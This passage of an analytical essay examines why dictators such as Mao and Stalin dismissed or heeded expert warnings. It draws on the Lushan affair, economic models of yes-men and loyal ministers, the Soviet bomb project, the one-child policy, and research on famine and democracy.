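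Even in 1958, though, Mao heard some doubts. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, recalled in his memoirs that party leaders at a meeting late that year discussed harvest claims well above 375 million tonnes. Peng told the meeting he did not believe them, and Mao chose 375 million as the figure to publish. If Peng remembered this correctly, Mao knew the reports were inflated but underestimated by how much.

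### What Peng wrote at Lushan, and how Mao answered

Mao had begun to correct some of the campaign's excesses by the spring of 1959. In April he circulated a report that about 25 million people in 15 provinces were short of food, and he told officials to ignore impossible targets. When party leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan in July, many expected the corrections to continue.

Peng came from a poor village in Hunan and had commanded the Chinese forces in Korea. He had no training in agronomy, but he had toured his home province the previous autumn and heard what farmers thought of the harvest figures. On 14 July he sent Mao a private letter. He began with the Leap's successes and said inexperience had made some mistakes unavoidable, then warned of exaggeration, waste and fanaticism. He blamed no individual, and even implied that he and others had failed to follow Mao's wise advice.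 He asked only for "an earnest analysis" of the lessons.

Mao had the letter printed and handed out to everyone at the meeting. On 23 July he gave a speech in which he accepted some responsibility, especially for the steel campaign and the chaos it had caused. But he treated the letter as an attack on himself, and said that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another. The leaders had to choose between the two men and sided with Mao. The party condemned Peng and three others as an anti-party clique and kept Peng under house arrest for the rest of the Leap.

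The Central Committee met at Lushan in August to confirm the verdict. At the same session the government cut its figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, and Premier Zhou Enlai admitted that the government had decided to leave backyard steel out of the production figures. The party conceded much of Peng's criticism of exaggeration and waste in the same month that it punished him for it.

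Mao's motives were probably political. Peng controlled the army and had just returned from a tour of the Soviet bloc, where he had met Khrushchev. A few days after Peng wrote his letter, Khrushchev publicly disparaged communes. Mao suspected that the two were working together.

After Lushan the party began a campaign against "right opportunism", which punished more than three million members and officials. The harvest figures suggest what this did to reporting:

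| Harvest | Official claim at the time (million tonnes) | Later official figure (million tonnes) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, as first announced | 375 | 200 | 88% |
| 1958, as revised at Lushan | 250 | 200 | 25% |
| 1959, as announced in March 1960 | 270 | 170 | 59% |

By August 1959 the government had removed most of the exaggeration from its grain figures. Seven months later the exaggeration had more than doubled, and the state was claiming that output had grown by 8 per cent when it had fallen by 15 per cent. These are the published figures, and Mao may have seen more accurate ones in private. Still, officials had watched the party ruin one of its most famous generals over a polite letter. This gave them a strong reason to report a good harvest in the autumn of 1959, when the state was deciding how much grain to take.

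### The dictator's dilemma

Wintrobe sets out his idea in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). One of his examples is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Nero often entered musical contests while he was emperor, but he had no way of knowing whether anyone liked his music.

The argument rests on the assumption that a ruler can punish people for what they say but can't observe what they think. Frightened people therefore praise him whether or not they support him, so he learns little from their praise. If he responds to his uncertainty by frightening them more, he learns even less.

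Fear can make a report of success nearly worthless, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new farming method is as likely to fail as to work, and that officials always report success when it works. If nine in ten officials would admit a failure, a report of success should raise the ruler's confidence that the method works from 50 to 91 per cent. If only one in ten would admit a failure because the rest are too afraid, the same report should raise it to just 53 per cent.

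Wintrobe concludes that repression alone can't keep a ruler safe, and that successful dictators also buy the loyalty of at least some groups. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu found out too late how little support he had. In December 1989 party officials assembled a crowd of tens of thousands for him to address. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

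*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2025), by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach and colleagues, models the idea formally. Repression hides the ruler's true popularity from both him and the opposition. He must then decide whether to mobilize his forces without knowing whether the threat is real. Partly competitive elections can ease the problem because they reveal some of the discontent.

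Both works are mainly about loyalty, which differs from a harvest in two ways. A ruler may accept not knowing exactly how many people hate him, because his enemies don't know either, but not knowing how much wheat he has brings no similar benefit. Grain, unlike loyalty, can also be weighed, and Mao could have sent people he trusted to do this in a few dozen stores.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

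People often tell a superior what he already thinks, even when the worst he can do is withhold a bonus. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a model in which this can happen in an ordinary firm without anyone being afraid or even averse to risk.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss wants to estimate some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine, and already has a rough idea. A worker can get a better estimate by working hard, and the boss wants to reward him for doing so. But neither of them will learn the true answer, so the boss can only judge the worker's estimate by comparing it with his own, and he pays more when the two are close.

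This works well as long as the worker does not know what the boss thinks. His best guess at the boss's opinion is then his own honest estimate, because both are trying to measure the same thing. But if he can pick up hints about the boss's opinion, he earns more by moving his report towards what he thinks the boss believes.

Suppose an agronomist's trials suggest that a new wheat will yield 2 tonnes per hectare, and he hears a rumour that the minister expects 6. Assume that all errors are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the trials, 4 for the minister's opinion and 1 for the rumour, and that nobody has any other information. The best estimate of the yield is about 2.7 tonnes. It gives the trials five times as much weight as the rumour, because the rumour includes the minister's errors as well as its own. But if the minister rewards him for agreeing, the agronomist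 should report his best guess at the minister's opinion. To make that guess, he should give the rumour five times as much weight as the trials, so he reports 5.3 tonnes. The minister then concludes that an independent expert has nearly confirmed his view.

Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to drop such rewards altogether, accepting less effort in exchange for more honesty. He also finds that the pressure to conform tends to centralize decisions, since a boss who can't trust reports from below has less reason to delegate.

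*Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in this position should hide his opinion for as long as he can, whereas real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their views plain. It suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Dominance seems the better explanation for Mao, who had no superior and made his views on sparrows and steel known to the whole country. When he announced how deep farmers should plough, he was giving an order, and an official who agreed was showing obedience rather than giving his own estimate of the best depth.

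Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that effort and honesty need not conflict, because the right contract will lead a worker both to try hard and to report truthfully. But a contract helps only if the worker expects his employer to honour it, and a Soviet agronomist had no court in which to enforce one against Stalin.

Prendergast's model also assumes that the truth never comes out. This fits the first years of a breeding programme quite well, but the true size of a wheat harvest normally becomes clear within months, as people need the grain for food. In China, the state's grain collection delayed this discovery. Officials who had claimed an impossible harvest could still deliver the quota by taking the food that farmers needed, and the full granaries then appeared to confirm the claim.

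### Loyal ministers and competent ones

Rulers also choose who advises them. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that the danger of treason may lead a rational dictator to choose a mediocre minister, or vizier.

A plotter may make an offer to a minister close to the ruler. If the minister joins and the plot succeeds with his help, the new ruler rewards him, but if it fails, the old ruler executes him. A competent minister is better at telling which plots will succeed, so he knows when treason is worth the risk. An incompetent one can't tell, so loyalty is his safest choice.

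As an example with invented numbers, suppose a minister gains 10 from a successful betrayal, loses 30 from a failed one, and gets 0 for staying loyal, and that half of all plots are strong enough to succeed. A minister who can't tell which plots are strong would lose 10 on average by joining one, so he never does. A minister who can always tell joins every strong plot, and the ruler falls. A minister who judges correctly with probability *p* gains on average from joining a plot that looks strong if 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.75. The ruler is therefore safe only if his ministers judge plots correctly no more than three-quarters of the time.

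The ruler could try to buy the loyalty of a more competent minister. A reward of 5 for staying loyal would raise the limit from 0.75 to 0.875. But the minister has to believe that the ruler will pay, and no court can enforce the promise. The ruler can also threaten execution, but he can carry it out only if he survives. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators give up competence for loyalty, and that weak and vulnerable ones, who face more plots, give up the most.

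In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the model's two creators calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. It is also limited as an explanation of bad farm policy, because the competence that endangers the ruler in the model is skill at judging plots. An expert on wheat may have no idea whether a coup will succeed. Under the model, Stalin had no reason to prefer Lysenko to Vavilov, since neither was in a position to overthrow him.

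The evidence is also mixed for Mao's choice of a defence minister, where the model should work better. He replaced Peng with Lin Biao, one of the ablest commanders of the civil war, although the model predicts a mediocre appointee. By the party's account, Lin did pose the danger the model describes. It accused him in 1971 of plotting a coup, after he had died in a plane crash while fleeing the country.

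### A model of reports that get steadily worse

None of these models says what happens over time. The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze tries to supply this. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a paper that borrows Wintrobe's phrase for its title, imagines a ruler who has a plan for some quantity, such as steel or grain, and corrects course whenever reports suggest that the country is off the plan. The central equation is

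dv = α(−v + e)dt + σdW

Here *v* is the true deviation from the plan, which is negative when output falls short. The error in the advisers' reports is *e*, which is negative when they hide a shortfall. The ruler sees only *v* − *e*. How quickly his orders take effect is measured by α. The last term adds random shocks, such as bad weather or price changes, and σ sets their size.

In an example without shocks, output is 10 below plan. If the advisers are honest, *e* is 0, so the ruler sees −10 and orders corrections until the gap closes. If they hide the whole shortfall, *e* is −10. The ruler sees −10 − (−10) = 0 and does nothing, so output stays 10 below plan indefinitely.

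The same reports do harm even if output starts exactly on plan. The ruler then sees a surplus of 10 that does not exist and moves workers or land to other uses, until output has fallen by the amount that his advisers are hiding. With Putkaradze's value for α of 0.5 per month, this takes about a year:

| Months | True deviation if output starts at −10 and reports are honest | True deviation if output starts on plan and reports are 10 too high | What the misled ruler sees |
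|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 2 | −3.7 | −6.3 | +3.7 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −9.5 | +0.5 |
| 12 | 0.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |

China's planners did much the same in the autumn of 1958, when they responded to an imaginary surplus by sowing less grain.

Putkaradze's second equation, de = −kg(e, v)dt, lets the error grow. Because *g* is never negative, the advisers' deception can increase but never decrease. He reasons that if an adviser suddenly became honest, things would appear to have got worse. The adviser would have to find an excuse or admit that he had lied, and he could lose his job or his life either way. At first, *g* is roughly the size of the true deviation, because advisers have more to hide when things go badly. It levels off once the lies are so large that adding to them at the same rate would make them less believable.

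In the two equations, a shortfall below plan leads to a larger lie, which weakens the ruler's corrections and so increases the shortfall. At Putkaradze's chosen values, the hidden gap at first doubles roughly every 15 months. Without shocks, a country that began above its plan could avoid this forever, but the model's random shocks push it below plan within months. In his simulations, a new dictator with honest advisers cuts the deviation from plan to about a tenth of its initial size within a year or so. The deviation then grows again, and within about twelve years it is several times its initial size, though the ruler sees only a small problem throughout.

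Adding advisers doesn't help the ruler much. Putkaradze simulates a ruler who averages the reports of ten advisers, with or without discussion among them, and finds that the average still hides the true decline. Averaging removes errors that differ from one adviser to the next, but these advisers all err in the same direction.

The conclusion that the decline is inevitable depends heavily on the assumption that lies never shrink. Putkaradze allows one exception, for skilled advisers who quietly correct small errors when output is close to plan, and finds that these corrections make the system more stable. China is a bigger exception, since its government cut its harvest claim by a third in 1959.

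Putkaradze also compares the model with Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. Since he has no record of what Stalin was told, he uses the official harvest figures as the plan and treats their difference from later Western estimates as the true deviation. He sets α and *k* in advance and fits two other numbers to the data, one for the point at which advisers grow cautious and one for timing. In the fitted model, the hidden shortfall grows by just under 1 million tonnes a year, and advisers begin to hold back once they are hiding about 1.6 million tonnes, or 2.5 per cent of the harvest.

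This shows that the model can produce a curve of about the right shape with plausible numbers, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism is correct. There are at most thirteen yearly observations, and any account in which exaggeration grew during the 1930s would fit them about as well. The simulated paths vary as much as the real data only because Putkaradze calculated σ to make them match. He based *k*, the speed at which advisers become corrupt, on the eight to ten years that democracies tend to keep their leaders, not on any measurement of Soviet officials.

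The data also can't show whether a ruler was deceived or was deceiving others. From 1933 the Soviet government based its harvest figures on estimates of the crop standing in the fields, without subtracting what farmers lost in cutting, carting and threshing it. Part of the gap that Putkaradze attributes to frightened advisers therefore came from a counting method that the leadership itself had adopted. He cites historians who argue that even Stalin did not know the true figures during the famine. They may well be right about the exact tonnage, but Stalin did not need that figure to know that people were starving.

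### What Stalin and Mao heard anyway

The secret police sent Stalin regular reports from the countryside, which in 1932 and 1933 described hunger, deaths and sometimes cannibalism. The police had no reason to make collective farming look successful, so they were a partial check on the agricultural officials. But their job was to find enemies, and they often blamed empty barns on sabotage or hoarding, so Stalin could read that a village was starving but be misled about why.

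Stalin also received private letters. In April 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov, who lived in a grain district on the Don, wrote to him in detail about how officials beat farmers and drove families out into the cold to make them give up grain. Stalin sent the district food and an investigator, who confirmed much of the story. Stalin thanked Sholokhov and agreed that some officials had behaved badly, but added that the farmers were not as innocent as they looked and were waging a silent war against Soviet power by withholding grain. He accepted many of Sholokhov's facts but kept the policy because he believed that the hungry people were his opponents.

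Stalin had changed course more readily in March 1930, when police reports described peasant riots across much of the country. He blamed over-eager local officials and let millions of families leave the collective farms, though the campaign resumed later that year. Riots could threaten the regime in a way that starvation did not, because starving people are usually too weak to rebel.

Mao's sources were similar. He sent secretaries and bodyguards to their home villages to report on conditions, and ordinary people wrote to Beijing about the hunger. Local officials tried to block these reports. In Xinyang, the prefecture that includes Guangshan county, they had the post office hold back some 12,000 letters, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng. The news reached Mao in the autumn of 1960, after perhaps a million people there had died. He approved relief measures and blamed the disaster on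 class enemies who had seized power in the local party.

Missing information therefore explains much about the autumn of 1958 and some of what happened in Xinyang. It explains little about Lushan, because Mao had read about the hunger in April and read Peng's letter in July. It also does not explain why Stalin kept encouraging Lysenko in 1947 after reading the results of the failed wheat trials.

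Tact did not determine whether a warning succeeded either. Peng had taken care not to blame Mao, but Mao ruined him anyway. Yet three months after the Central Committee condemned Peng, Mao took up an equally tactful report on sparrows, and he later called off the killing of the birds. One obvious difference between the two cases is that Peng commanded an army.

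## When did the same rulers listen to experts?

Stalin gave nuclear physicists almost unlimited resources while he let Lysenko destroy Soviet genetics. In 1955, two years before he turned on his intellectuals, Mao asked a physicist and a geologist to teach him about uranium. The popular explanation is that rulers spare the scientists who build their bombs. Vizgin (1999) argues that Soviet physicists used the atomic project as a "nuclear shield" against ideological attack, and so avoided what happened to biology in 1948. There is good evidence that the project protected individual physicists, but weaker evidence for the most famous example, a physics conference that officials planned for March 1949 and never held.

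### The physics conference of March 1949

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles, often predicts only how likely an outcome is. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that what anyone can say about a particle also depends on what the experimenter chooses to measure. Soviet philosophy taught that matter exists independently of any observer and that people can come to know it, so critics could accuse Bohr's followers of "idealism", roughly the belief that mind comes before matter. They made similar complaints about Einstein's theory of relativity.

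These arguments were also part of a quarrel over jobs and money. Kojevnikov (2019), who used archives to reconstruct how the conference was planned, finds that the main division was between Moscow University and the Academy of Sciences. The university's physicists resented the academy's hold on journals, privileges and funds, and in 1944 they had refused to return Igor Tamm to the chair of theoretical physics he had founded. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, also warns against exaggerating ideology's role and points to rivalries that deepened during the war.

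In November 1948, three months after the session that condemned genetics, the ministry of higher education drafted a request to the Central Committee for a national physics conference, on the grounds that physicists were not criticizing idealism. Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, also signed the request, after adding that the academy would take part. Kojevnikov thinks Vavilov wanted to give the academy a say, because Lysenko had won partly by settling the genetics dispute before the academy could react.

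An organizing committee met forty-one times in three months. University physicists attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often. In its draft resolution, the committee accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of servility towards the West, and Pyotr Kapitsa of "cosmopolitanism", a charge officials at the time aimed mostly at Jews, though Kapitsa was not Jewish. The committee also asked for more research money for the universities.

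Nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics but not banned a theory. That may be too reassuring, because Stalin had taken over the plans for the biology session late, and he could have done the same with the physics conference.

The committee reserved a hall for 600 delegates and printed the invitations. But 21 March, the opening day, passed without a conference.

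### Who called it off?

In the usual story, the credit goes to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project. One version goes back to his assistant, Igor Golovin. In it, the police chief Beria suggested purging physics of quantum mechanics and relativity, Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both, and Beria passed this on to Stalin. In another version, Kurchatov warned Stalin directly.

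David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the first full history of the project, accepts that the bomb saved the physicists from the conference. The American Spectator's review of the book, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), repeats what Stalin supposedly told Beria: "Leave them in peace." People often add, "We can always shoot them later." In TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb*, however, Stalin makes that remark when Beria wants to arrest a few scientists, and the conference isn't mentioned. Neither sentence is a reliable record of Stalin's words.

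Kojevnikov found no document that supports the story, and he says the surviving papers mention neither Beria nor Stalin. He adds that nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm physics, and that Kurchatov had not yet proved he could build a bomb.

His own account is less dramatic. On 2 April the minister of higher education asked the Central Committee to approve 10 May as the new date for the conference. Vavilov, who had signed every earlier request, did not sign this one. Dmitrii Shepilov, who now directed the party's propaganda department, forwarded the request with a note that the organizers had prepared badly and should postpone the conference, but he did not propose a date. The Central Committee's Secretariat, which handled many decisions a day, approved his wording, apparently without much discussion. Vavilov seems to have been in the room on other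 business. Nobody set a new date, and in October an official filed the papers with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the conference.

This evidence is much better than the anecdotes, but it explains only what happened in April, not why the conference failed to open on 21 March. Stalin sometimes gave important orders aloud, so the lack of a document does not rule out his involvement. Kurchatov's position can also be read the other way, because five months before the first test Stalin could hardly do without him.

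Stronger evidence supports a more modest claim, that the project protected people who worked on it. According to Kojevnikov, the organizing committee did not attack them, although it did attack Landau, who was doing calculations for the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway retells a story from Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory. One of Khariton's physicists, Lev Altshuler, had openly defended genetics against Lysenko, and a party group came to investigate him. Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler. Beria asked whether he really did, and then left Altshuler alone. This is also a recollection, but it comes from Khariton, who took part in the conversation.

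Some of this protection later extended to geneticists. From 1956, physics institutes took in genetics laboratories, partly because the nuclear programme needed to know how radiation affects heredity.

### How Beria checked experts he did not trust

Stalin made building an atomic bomb the state's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima, although the war had just killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

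Beria ran the Soviet atomic project without trusting its scientists. When they started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was working. When Anatoly Alexandrov showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he knew it was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria answered that someone could have heated it, so Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it stayed warm. After the first bomb test in August 1949, Beria drove to find a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same. Scientists also told each other that Beria had a list of who would die if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but takes the story as a sign of how the scientists saw their position.

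Stalin relied heavily on what Lysenko told him about wheat, but Beria had spies to inform him about the bomb. They had supplied the American plutonium design, and Kurchatov hid its source from most of his own staff. In 1948 the leadership set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb and showed the spies' material to only one of them. A scientist who does not know what his superior already knows can do little better than report his honest estimate, and Prendergast's workers tell the truth under the same condition.

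Even so, the physicists' advice often had little effect until a foreign rival acted. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it because the German army was approaching the city and Beria suspected a trick. In the summer of 1949 the physicists advised Beria to go ahead with a hydrogen bomb, and again nothing happened. At the end of January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would build one, and before the end of February Stalin signed two decrees to start the work.

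In March 1954 Kurchatov and several fellow physicists also warned the leadership in writing that a war fought with 50 to 100 hydrogen bombs could end all life on earth. Khrushchev already took the danger seriously. He recalled that he could not sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons until he decided that nobody could use them. In 1959 he told his generals that even victory in a war could be catastrophic.

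Khrushchev, who kept Lysenko in favour, believed physicists about a danger he could not see for himself. But he went on making nuclear threats, over Berlin for example, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested the most powerful bomb ever built. He also did not want the public to hear the warning. When Georgii Malenkov, then prime minister, said in March 1954 that another world war would mean the end of civilization, his colleagues made him take it back.

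### How far the bomb protected Chinese scientists

Mao decided to build a bomb on 15 January 1955, after American nuclear threats over Korea and Taiwan. In Wang's account of the meeting, the physicist Qian Sanqiang (no relation to the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen) brought a Geiger counter, a radiation detector, and set it off with a piece of uranium in his pocket. The leaders laughed with delight, and Mao said they were like primary-school pupils having a lesson. Wang thinks the decision raised the standing of scientists, because their class background now mattered less than whether they could make the bomb work.

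Chinese scientists had only partial protection from the beginning. During the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, Zhang Jinfu, the Academy of Sciences' party secretary, persuaded Mao that China had too few talented scientists to lose them. The academy sheltered some of its senior researchers, but the party still persecuted 167 people at the academy's Beijing institutions, 11 of them professors or associate professors. University scientists had less protection and suffered more. A year later, during the Great Leap Forward, serious work at Qian Xuesen's missile institute stopped while the staff made steel.

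In 1959 the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear assistance, and China had to rely on its own scientists. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed science policy, worried about the harm the Leap had done to the nuclear and missile programmes. In 1961 he issued a fourteen-point policy, including an instruction to permit research with no foreseeable use. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

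Less than two years later Mao began the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party and among educated people. Qian Sanqiang spent years in labour camps. Radicals persecuted Zhang and attacked Nie for caring too much about modernization. In June 1968 a group beat to death Yao Tongbin, an expert on rocket materials, during fighting between factions at the missile ministry. Premier Zhou Enlai then had officials list the scientists they had to protect.

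The weapons programmes continued throughout, and China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. Mao evidently wanted the weapons more than he wanted to keep individual scientists safe, and Qian Sanqiang was easier to do without once the bomb worked. Holloway similarly says that Beria protected Jewish physicists only as long as they were useful.

### Physics and genetics compared

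Five differences might explain why Stalin listened to one group of scientists and not the other:

| | The atomic bomb | Soviet genetics and crop breeding |
|---|---|---|
| How soon does failure show? | On the day of the test, after years of work | After one season for a seed treatment, after ten years or more for a new variety |
| Can people hide it? | Hardly, since the ruler's own men watch the test | From the public, yes, because yields vary from field to field |
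| Will a foreign rival exploit it? | Yes, and perhaps at once | Only slowly, by growing more food |
| Has the ruler staked his own ideas on the answer? | Stalin had no theory of the atom, though Lenin had written on the philosophy of physics | Stalin believed in the inheritance of acquired traits |
| Does an insider promise quicker results? | Nobody the ruler believed | Lysenko did |

Quick failure was not enough to change Stalin's mind. Stalin's branched wheat failed within a season, and he kept backing Lysenko even though Lysenko himself had reported the yields to him. Newspapers hid the larger failure of 1948 from everyone else. The bomb also gave a quick result, but that result was very hard to hide.

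The delay over the hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that a foreign rival matters. The scientists were the same in 1949 and 1950, as was their advice, and Stalin's interest changed only after Truman's announcement. (Beria was also busy with the first atomic test until August 1949, but he waited another five months after that.)

A ruler may still side with specialists when no rival could exploit a mistake. In June 1950 Stalin intervened in linguistics, where followers of Nikolai Marr had imposed a "new doctrine on language" much as Lysenko had imposed his biology. After a debate in *Pravda*, to which Stalin contributed, the state dropped Marr's doctrine and returned to the traditional comparison of languages. A bad theory of grammar would not have helped an enemy, and nobody could have tested it in a season. Stalin was still deciding a scientific question by decree, but this time the better-qualified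 side won. His involvement was exceptional, as academics alone organized most of the critical discussions of those years (Kojevnikov, 2020).

The sparrow campaign shows that a ruler can abandon even his own idea. Mao had personally condemned the birds, but he gave way in 1960. Nobody in China had built a career on killing sparrows, as Lysenko had on his theories, and Mao lost little by putting bedbugs on the list of pests instead. Khrushchev, by contrast, had no deep belief in Lamarck's biology when he came to power, if Medvedev is right, yet Lysenko's promise of bigger harvests was enough to keep the doctrine in favor for another decade. In this small sample, an insider who promised quick results did at least as much damage as a ruler's own theory.

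However, the effect of a foreign threat can't be separated from the effects of the last two features in these cases, because in every field that a rival made urgent, the ruler also had no favourite theory and no favourite who claimed to have a shortcut. Kapitsa came closest to offering one. In November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was a conductor who could not read the score, and urged a cheaper Soviet route to the bomb instead of copying the Americans. But Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense, and Kapitsa left the project. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done if he had held a theory of nuclear fission, or if a physicist he trusted had promised him a bomb in half the time.

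### Song Jian and the one-child policy

A ruler can also err by listening to an able scientist on a subject outside the scientist's field. Qian Xuesen's 1958 harvest estimate is a small example. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes a much larger one in *Just One Child* (2008), her history of how China came to limit most couples to one child.

Song Jian, a missile scientist and protégé of Qian, specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering something towards a target by correcting its course as it moves. On a trip to Europe in 1978 he learned that a Dutch mathematician had applied the same equations to population, with the birth rate as the steering mechanism. Song and his colleagues ran the calculation for China on computers that few social scientists could use. They projected that if women went on having three children each, the population would pass 4 billion by 2080.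 If women had one each, it would peak at just over 1 billion and fall below 400 million by 2080. The team thought the best population for China was 650 to 700 million.

The arithmetic was sound. If women have three children each, about half of them girls, and a few die young, each generation of mothers is roughly 40 per cent larger than the one before. That growth would more than triple the population in a century, and China's many young people would push the total higher still. The assumption that births would stay at three per woman unless the state forced them down was weaker. Chinese women had averaged nearly six children in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, under an earlier and often coercive campaign for later marriage and smaller families.

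Greenhalgh argues that the leaders gave Song's figures too much weight because he had the prestige of weapons science and used equations and computers that his listeners could not challenge. Missile engineers knew little about life in villages, where parents depended on sons for farm work and support in old age. In September 1980 the party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. In 1983, at the height of enforcement, doctors sterilized about 20 million people.

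The most serious objection is that the leaders may have chosen the expert whose projections suited a decision they had nearly made. In October 1978 the party was already telling couples that one child was best and two the most they should have. In June 1979 Chen Yun, one of its most senior leaders, said privately that couples should be allowed only one. Song presented his projections to China's population specialists that December. Greenhalgh recognizes that the leaders already wanted strict limits. Her case is stronger for the next step, in which Song helped persuade them that a one-child rule for almost everyone, including farmers, was necessary and possible.

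In *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai find that as much as three-quarters of the fall in births since 1970 came before the policy began. They attribute most of the later fall to economic development. If they are right, the state used a great deal of force and reduced births only modestly.

Unlike Lysenko, Song was a real expert, did not invent his results, and could not have his critics arrested. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful of the leaders who adopted the one-child policy, also lacked the unchecked power of Mao, who had died in 1976. He had to share decisions with other party elders, including Chen Yun. The leaders also had advice from Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a party school in Shanxi province, who argued at the December 1979 meeting for letting every couple have two children, several years apart. In 1985 the government let him try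 this in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi. The county's population grew no faster than the country's, but the government kept the one-child policy for another thirty years.

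## Do governments with domestic checks make the same mistakes?

Lysenkoism and the Great Leap Forward are famous because they ended so badly, and cases where a dictator heeded a warning and dropped a bad idea get less attention. The two disasters therefore can't show how often unchecked rulers dismiss good warnings, or whether elected governments do so less often. Answering those questions would require a list of the warnings that experts gave to both kinds of government, including warnings that turned out to be wrong, and no such list exists.

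Selective samples can also make dictatorships look more successful than they are. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, points out that early statistical studies of democracy and growth tended to cover only some autocracies, mostly the economically successful ones. Those studies usually found that democracy slowed growth or made no difference to it. Studies with fuller samples and better methods more often find that democracy helps growth.

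Researchers can at least compare famine deaths and economic growth across many countries that weren't chosen because they had disasters. Both outcomes are indirect evidence, since neither measures how a leader treats advice.

### Famine and the free press

Amartya Sen has long argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He thinks famines are easy to prevent because a government can give the poorest people paid work so they can buy food. A government that faces elections, an opposition and independent newspapers has a strong reason to do this. Sen argues that China left its policies uncorrected for three years because it had none of these. His main contrast is with India, where about 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, but where no famine on that scale has occurred since independence in 1947.

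The word "substantial" matters here. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) examines the Indian state of Bihar, where the harvest failed in 1966. Registered deaths rose above normal by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967. In a population of about 50 million, that would be about 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second. Other scholars consider the registers too poor to support any figure, but few now accept the official claim that nobody starved.

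Bihar's politicians were also much less responsive than Sen's argument predicts. The central government at first refused to accept how bad things were, though the same party ran the state government. The state government would not declare a famine before an election. After it lost, its successor declared one. Bihar then received about 2.5 million tonnes of grain, roughly half of what it had asked for, mostly from the United States. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) uses the same famine to challenge Sen's account of what elections and newspapers achieve.

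Plümper and Neumayer explain such behaviour by the votes at stake. People who aren't hungry pay for relief through taxes or higher food prices. If the hungry are a small minority, even an elected government may lose more support by helping them than by doing nothing. An autocrat faces a similar choice, but he can protect the few people he depends on and let everyone else starve, while an elected government usually depends on too many voters to do that. In data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000, they find support for a weaker version of Sen's claim, that famine deaths can happen in democracies but are likely to be lower.

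The difference in scale is still very large. Even if the Bihar registers were right, about 4.5 people per thousand died over two years. If China's famine killed 30 million people, it killed about 46 per thousand across the whole country.

Sen does not think democracy prevents every kind of hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had nearly 4 million more deaths a year in the 1980s than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. At that pace, India lost as many extra people every eight years as China had lost in its famine. Poor nutrition and bad clinics killed them gradually, and newspapers seldom reported it. If elections and a free press work mainly by making disasters embarrassing, they should work best when the harm is sudden and visible.

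### Do autocracies do worse, or just vary more?

One group of countries can have more disasters than another because its results are worse on average or because they vary more. Suppose that two groups both grow by an average of 2 per cent a year and that their growth rates are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points in the first group and 4 in the second. About one country in 740 in the first group will shrink by more than 4 per cent a year, compared with one in 15 in the second. Countries in the second group will also be about fifty times as likely to grow by more than 8 per cent a year, so a historian who looked only at disasters would wrongly conclude that their governments were worse on average.

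Knutsen measured both the average and the spread, using average growth in income per person in each country and decade since 1790:

| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Worst tenth of decades: growth at or below | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Worst twentieth of decades: growth at or below | −2.7% | −0.5% |

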